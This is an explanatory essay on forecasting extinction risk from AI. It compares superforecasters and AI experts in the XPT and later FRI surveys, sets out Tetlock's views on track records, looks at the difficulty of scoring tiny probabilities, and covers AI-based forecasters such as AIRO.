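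The two groups also wanted different evidence. The sceptics would respond most to new lethal technologies and to real demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. The concerned group cared more about progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Karger mentioned that a long war between major powers would also change this group's estimates. Both groups would revise their estimates a good deal if people they respected changed their minds. This could be conformity, but the authors think it more likely that people would take such a change as a sign of important new information.

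### Where they agreed

Both groups expected AI to surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

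The sceptics gave a 30% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. The outcomes included extinction, a halving of the population, and average human well-being below 4 out of 10. These forecasts are much closer partly because the period is longer and the list includes outcomes that people would survive, so they don't show that the groups nearly agree about extinction.

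Still, 30% is high for people called sceptics. Many of them found even their estimates for this century worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". They tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and often started from the fact that humans drove many less intelligent species to extinction when they arrived.

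### Tetlock's statements on relative weight

Tetlock does not appear to have said since the XPT whether superforecasters or experts deserve more weight on AI risk. In his work on AIRO, which Harford describes, he adds AI models as a third source of forecasts but does not rank the other two. The best evidence of his view comes from before the tournament, and it is mixed.

In the 2022 plan, Karger and colleagues listed ten challenges for studying existential risk. The first four were balancing rigour with relevance, finding good questions, explaining forecasts and turning them into advice. "No one knows who will prove most adept" at these, they wrote, and they asked how researchers should blend the skills of generalists and specialists. They expected the heroes of such tournaments to be people who keep updating short-range beliefs, more than visionaries with a long view. That favours superforecasters,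 who have this habit, though experts can have it too.

According to Open Philanthropy's 2016 notes, Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's forecasting project, had typically found in its workshops with other organisations that specialist insiders forecast better than outside generalists. People who cite Tetlock against experts rarely mention this finding.

This is hard to reconcile with his comment in 2019 that he was not so sure experts are good at generating answers. He may have had different people in mind. Insiders at a company may forecast their own projects and see the results within months, while the political experts in his early research made predictions about distant countries and rarely faced consequences for being wrong. If so, specialists do well when they get regular feedback, and nobody gets regular feedback on forecasts of human extinction.

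The remark is also limited evidence because it is a summary by Open Philanthropy's staff, comes with no data, and concerns ordinary organisations rather than AI risk. In the same conversation, Tetlock suggested that Open Philanthropy could hire an outside forecaster as a benchmark. If its specialists failed to beat smart generalists in their own areas, that would show they had a lot of room to improve. He seems to have expected the specialists to win but thought it was worth checking.

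In 2020, Tetlock gave his most general rule, which was to favour recent forecasts from the people with the best records in the field. For AI, that would mean scoring individuals on AI questions and giving more weight to those who did well, whether they were superforecasters or experts. This is an inference from his method, and he has not published weights for the XPT.

### Karger's answer

Karger has given his own answer to the question, which shouldn't be taken as Tetlock's. He told Rodriguez and Harris that one might trust superforecasters because of their record, or trust experts if AI is changing so quickly that only people at the frontier understand it. But he resisted taking a weighted average of the two groups' forecasts, because the truth may lie outside the range between them. People may be unable to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a 1% risk, in which case both groups' estimates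 could be much too high.

Tetlock recommends trying both numbers. If a decision comes out the same with 0.3% and 3%, it doesn't matter which group is right. If the decision changes, the person making it should be less confident in it. This is sensible, but it doesn't help someone whose decision does change and who still has to make it. Rodriguez raised this problem with him, citing a study of whether scientific research is worth its risks. The study's results depended heavily on whose forecasts it used.

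### Does his research oblige people to side with superforecasters?

Some readers think Tetlock showed that experts forecast badly and superforecasters forecast well, so everyone should accept an extinction risk close to 0.38%. There are also more specific reasons to favor the superforecasters. Those in the XPT had access to earlier surveys of AI experts and remained unconvinced, so giving the experts extra weight might count their opinions twice. Extinction would also depend on war, politics and how governments respond, and AI researchers have no special expertise in those.

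But the argument holds only if superforecasters are better than AI specialists at this kind of question, and Tetlock has not shown that. His early study covered political experts. In the later result that people usually cite, the Good Judgment Project's forecasts, combined by its best algorithm, beat a thinly traded prediction market for intelligence analysts. When both groups used prediction markets, they performed about equally well. Much of the advantage may therefore have come from how the project combined its forecasts.

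More recent evidence on AI favours the AI experts over the superforecasters. In Todd's comparison, both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts came closer. Predicting progress is different from predicting extinction, and Karger found that people who disagreed about the risk often made similar short-range forecasts. Even so, it is hard to justify deferring to superforecasters because of their overall record while ignoring their record on AI.

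The superforecasters' low estimate of 0.38% is still evidence. They are careful people, many of them spent a long time on the question, and they have less of a professional stake in the danger being real. It would be unreasonable to dismiss their estimate, but someone can accept Tetlock's research without adopting it.

### What a choice of weights does

The calculation below is an illustration and not Tetlock's. It combines the XPT medians for AI extinction, 0.38% and 3%, first with a plain average and then on the odds scale that the Good Judgment Project used.

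| Weight on superforecasters | Plain average | Average on the odds scale |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 2.35% | 1.80% |
| One half | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| Three quarters | 1.04% | 0.64% |

Raising the superforecasters' weight from one-half to three-quarters lowers the plain average from 1.69% to about 1.04%. Keeping equal weights but switching to the odds scale has almost the same effect, so the choice of averaging method can matter as much as the choice of whom to trust.

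Extremizing would matter far more. An exponent of 2 would turn 1.07% into roughly 0.01%. But the exponent has to come from past questions with known answers, and there are none about human extinction, so there is no good reason to extremize here.

For some decisions the weights hardly matter. When FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. One sceptic in the 2023 study thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. The weights matter more when comparing the expected damage from AI with the cost of preventing it, because an eightfold difference in probability makes that damage eight times as large.

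## Whether a good forecasting record carries over to unprecedented technology

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about wars, elections and bond yields, most of which closed within a year. Anyone who cites that record to support the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk from AI assumes that their skill carries over to a new kind of event many decades away. Tetlock has given reasons for and against this assumption.

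Tetlock's best evidence that a good record carries over comes from events like Brexit, which critics told him were unique and so could not sensibly be given probabilities. In 2019 he told 80,000 Hours that his team had scored forecasts of hundreds of these "allegedly unique events" as a set. The best forecasters were fairly well calibrated and stayed that way over time, which suggests that the events had more in common with earlier ones than the critics thought. The questions also covered topics as different as Arctic sea ice, Colombian drug trafficking and Spanish bonds, and Tetlock pointed out that nobody is an expert on more than one or two such topics.

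In the same interview, Robert Wiblin passed on Nick Beckstead's argument that superforecasters do well on almost every subject anyone has tested, so they should probably do well over decades too. Tetlock replied that it depends on how quickly chance accumulates. He compared history to a new deck of cards, which loses its perfect order after about seven shuffles, but he didn't know how fast history gets shuffled. He guessed that superforecasters might have a small and shrinking advantage five to ten years ahead, and he did not expect them to do very well a generation ahead.

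Tetlock's data cannot settle this question. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, he said his longest political forecasts covered five to ten years. The longest in his work for the intelligence community covered 18 to 24 months, and most covered 12 months or less. A forecast made in 2022 about the year 2100 covers 78 years. Tetlock does trust long-range forecasts in subjects with a very strong scientific base, such as astronomers' forecasts of the sun's death billions of years from now. Some trends in computing may be regular enough to extrapolate for a while, but there is no comparable science of what happens after AI surpasses people.

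Training does not carry over easily either. Someone who learns to be well calibrated about poker hands may still be badly calibrated about the weather or interest rates. Tetlock told 80,000 Hours in 2017 that the carry-over was "somewhat on the modest side", though he thought calling it zero was too extreme. He advised people to practise on questions very similar to the ones they care about, but nobody can do that for human extinction. Superforecasters have talent and varied experience as well as training, so their skill may carry over better than training does.

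Tetlock addressed this most directly in an 80,000 Hours interview, when Wiblin asked which of his findings was most likely to be wrong. "When you hit historical discontinuity, I'm not sure there are superforecasters," he said, and he admitted that they would then disappear just when people need them most. His example was the First World War, because hardly anyone in 1910 expected a war that deadly.

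This makes it awkward to use the superforecasters' record as evidence about AI. Their judgement should count for a lot if AI develops gradually, because the future will then resemble the world in which they earned that record, but for much less if AI causes a sharp break in history. How far to trust their low estimate therefore depends partly on whether such a break is coming, which is a large part of what they were estimating.

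### Why tiny probabilities are hard to score

In the XPT, the median probability of human extinction caused by AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI specialists. Suppose a hundred independent questions each ask about a different rare disaster, and none of the disasters happens. If each disaster had a 0.38% chance of happening, the probability of this result would be 68%. With a 3% chance for each, it would be only 5%. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would end up about 93% confident in the lower one.

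Whether humanity goes extinct by 2100 is a single question, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it did. Humanity's chance of surviving is 99.62% on the lower estimate and 97% on the higher one. If humanity survived, someone who had thought the two estimates equally likely to be right would raise their confidence in the lower one from 50% to less than 51%.

The Brier score also gives forecasters little reason to get small probabilities right. Someone who says 3% instead of 0.38% about an event that doesn't happen scores less than 0.001 worse. Moving from 60% to 70% on an event that does happen improves the score by 0.07, nearly eighty times as much. Tetlock told 80,000 Hours that his tournaments reward people for forecasting events with chances between 5% and 95%. He said forecasters gain little from distinguishing one in 100,000 from one in a billion, although the difference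 is huge if the consequences are huge.

To measure how finely people can distinguish probabilities, his team has rounded their forecasts and checked whether accuracy suffers. Tetlock told Conversations with Tyler that the best forecasters can distinguish 10 to 15 degrees of uncertainty on geopolitical questions, compared with the seven that the US National Intelligence Council uses. If 15 degrees were evenly spaced, each would be almost seven percentage points wide, and 0.38% and 3% would fall into the same one. People may still be able to tell such numbers apart, but a test based on ordinary accuracy scores would barely detect the difference.

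In 2019, Tetlock suggested copying venture capitalists, who accept many failed investments so as not to miss the next Google. An organisation especially worried about a risk could ask forecasters to flag it even when they think it very unlikely. That may be wise if missing a real risk would be worse than raising a false alarm, but it doesn't make the forecasters' probabilities more accurate.

### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

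The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on these estimates at all. They say a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only with data on similar past events, a reliable theory, or a good track record. Car insurers have data on similar past events. Astronomers have some data and some theory, because they have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither data on similar events nor a reliable theory.

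They accept that track records are invaluable in geopolitics, and they quote Tetlock's argument that a Greek exit from the eurozone, which looked unprecedented in 2015, belongs to broader groups of events such as failed negotiations. But they think AI extinction is much less like anything in the past. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it. They say the comparisons people have tried for AI, such as animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That claim is too strong, but the comparisons are too loose to show whether 0.38% or 3% is closer to the right probability.

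They also argue that nobody could detect a forecaster who exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first had the better Brier score.

That number is so large mainly because the two are answering different questions, which adds a lot of luck to the comparison. If both answered the same questions, a rough calculation (not theirs) suggests that around 100,000 would be enough. If every question concerned an event with less than a 1% chance, around 1,000 would do. A tournament on rare events could therefore help identify some of the people who exaggerate small risks. The harder problem would remain, because someone good at estimating the chance of a dam failure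 or a coup may not be good at estimating the danger from AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using the numbers in public policy, but not to academics and companies making such forecasts. But a government that ignores the estimates still needs some view of how likely the risk is to decide how much to spend on it. Wiblin complained to Tetlock in 2019 that people round a 1% risk down to zero. Tetlock agreed, citing work by Kahneman and Amos Tversky that suggests people either ignore very small probabilities or greatly overweight them. Stating a number at least lets others see and challenge the judgement.

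Ezra Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris another reason to collect the estimates. Economists have surveyed forecasters about inflation and growth since the 1960s, he said, and tracking beliefs about existential risk would likewise show how they change over time. Inflation forecasters, however, soon learn whether they were right. Karger's point is a good argument for gathering the forecasts and studying the reasons behind them, but Narayanan and Kapoor are right that 0.38% or 3% shouldn't be treated like an insurer's accident rate.

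### How the short-range AI forecasts turned out

People can at least score the same forecasters on AI questions that have since been answered. FRI did this for the XPT in 2025, and superforecasters did worse than experts on AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the AI benchmark results that occurred, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

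The experts were closer, but they were also surprised. These results are correlated because the same advances in language models raised all the scores. A group that underestimated those advances would miss every question, so several misses may reflect one mistake.

FRI found no significant difference between superforecasters and experts in overall accuracy on the short-range questions, which covered much more than AI. People with more accurate short-range forecasts also didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-range risk. So the scores don't support deferring to either group on extinction.

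The pattern has continued since then. In October 2026, Todd reviewed a set of predictions that included forecasts he and others had made for FRI's expert panel. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most of the panel expected, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July.

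Todd chose which forecasts to review and was scoring himself, so his review is less rigorous than a tournament. But the misses are large and nearly all in the same direction. He also notes that most forecasters were right about one important thing, that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

People who predicted AI's abilities well may therefore have no special skill at predicting its consequences. Nardo (2026) makes this point in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, using the example of *What 2026 Looks Like*, a widely praised set of predictions. Its technical forecasts held up, while most of its political and cultural ones did not.

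### What the 2026 expert panel expects

FRI now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public regularly. The ninth wave ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports how the experts' estimates depend on the speed of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still just a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert forecasts for a catastrophe caused by AI:

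| Assumption about AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The estimate for 2100 is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress, so any overall estimate of the danger depends partly on a guess about speed. Forecasters have repeatedly guessed too low, which gives their short-range record some relevance to risk. Someone who accepts the experts' reasoning but expects faster progress than they do should put the risk above 5%.

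The AI specialists in the XPT had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, compared with the new panel's 5%. The panel has different members, so its lower estimate doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts when FRI asked about a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the public 35%. FRI's chief executive wrote in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty* that the two groups have so far tended to agree about the risks of AI helping people to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

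Superforecasters take AI's dangers seriously, but they disagree with the most worried specialists about whether a bad accident or attack could grow into something that kills everyone. Forecasts of smaller disasters will be tested over time, but both groups already expect such disasters, so seeing one happen may do little to settle the argument about extinction.

### Machine forecasters

Tetlock used to doubt that machines could forecast the kind of events his tournaments asked about. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* (2019), he said that algorithms easily beat people at Go and at screening loans but were not very helpful on whether the United States would soon be at war with Iran, though he suspected this would change. In March 2020 he said on *Conversations with Tyler* that he saw little evidence that machine intelligence could handle such questions, because it is hard to find how often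 similar events have happened.

That was a reasonable view of the systems of the time, which needed large sets of past examples. Language models can read the news, look for comparable cases and reason about them. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, and can base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he argued that language models could not compete with the best humans.

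The scores support him. FRI, whose president is Tetlock, runs a test called ForecastBench. Answering 50% to every question earns 50 points, and perfect foresight earns 100. Harford reports that superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. He cautions that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

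A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids that problem by giving both sides the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that a team of ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

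The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now uses such systems to forecast catastrophes in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a project Tetlock takes part in. According to AIRO, each AI model does its own web research and submits probabilities with a short explanation, and the forecasts update weekly. The published figure is the median of four leading models' forecasts.

When AIRO launched in September 2026, it put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Harford gives the 2050 figure as less than 5%, perhaps because he saw a different week's forecast. Tetlock appears not to have commented publicly on these numbers or on the ForecastBench results.

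The 12.3% is nearly six times the 2.13% that superforecasters gave for the same outcome in the XPT. Some of the difference may reflect four years of AI progress, but the models' own estimates for 2050 also varied, from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These models have similar records on short-range questions, so their disagreement suggests that accuracy on such questions isn't enough to determine the long-range risk.

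Astronomers can use small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones happen because the size and frequency of impacts follow a regular pattern. The smaller harms that AIRO tracks could help estimate the risk of larger ones only if AI accidents also follow such a pattern, and nobody has shown that they do.

Machine forecasters also seem to forecast AI progress poorly, as humans do. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI progress a forecasting anomaly because the best human and machine forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, that year. Todd reports that AI produced a solution to one of them in September.

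Alexander, who had talked to people at FRI, adds that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions (how likely one thing is if another happens first) when FRI tested them about a year earlier. His contacts believed AI had improved since then but was still behind top superforecasters. AIRO relies on conditional questions, such as how the danger would change if AI advanced faster than expected, and policymakers would need good answers to them to judge whether slowing AI down would make people safer.
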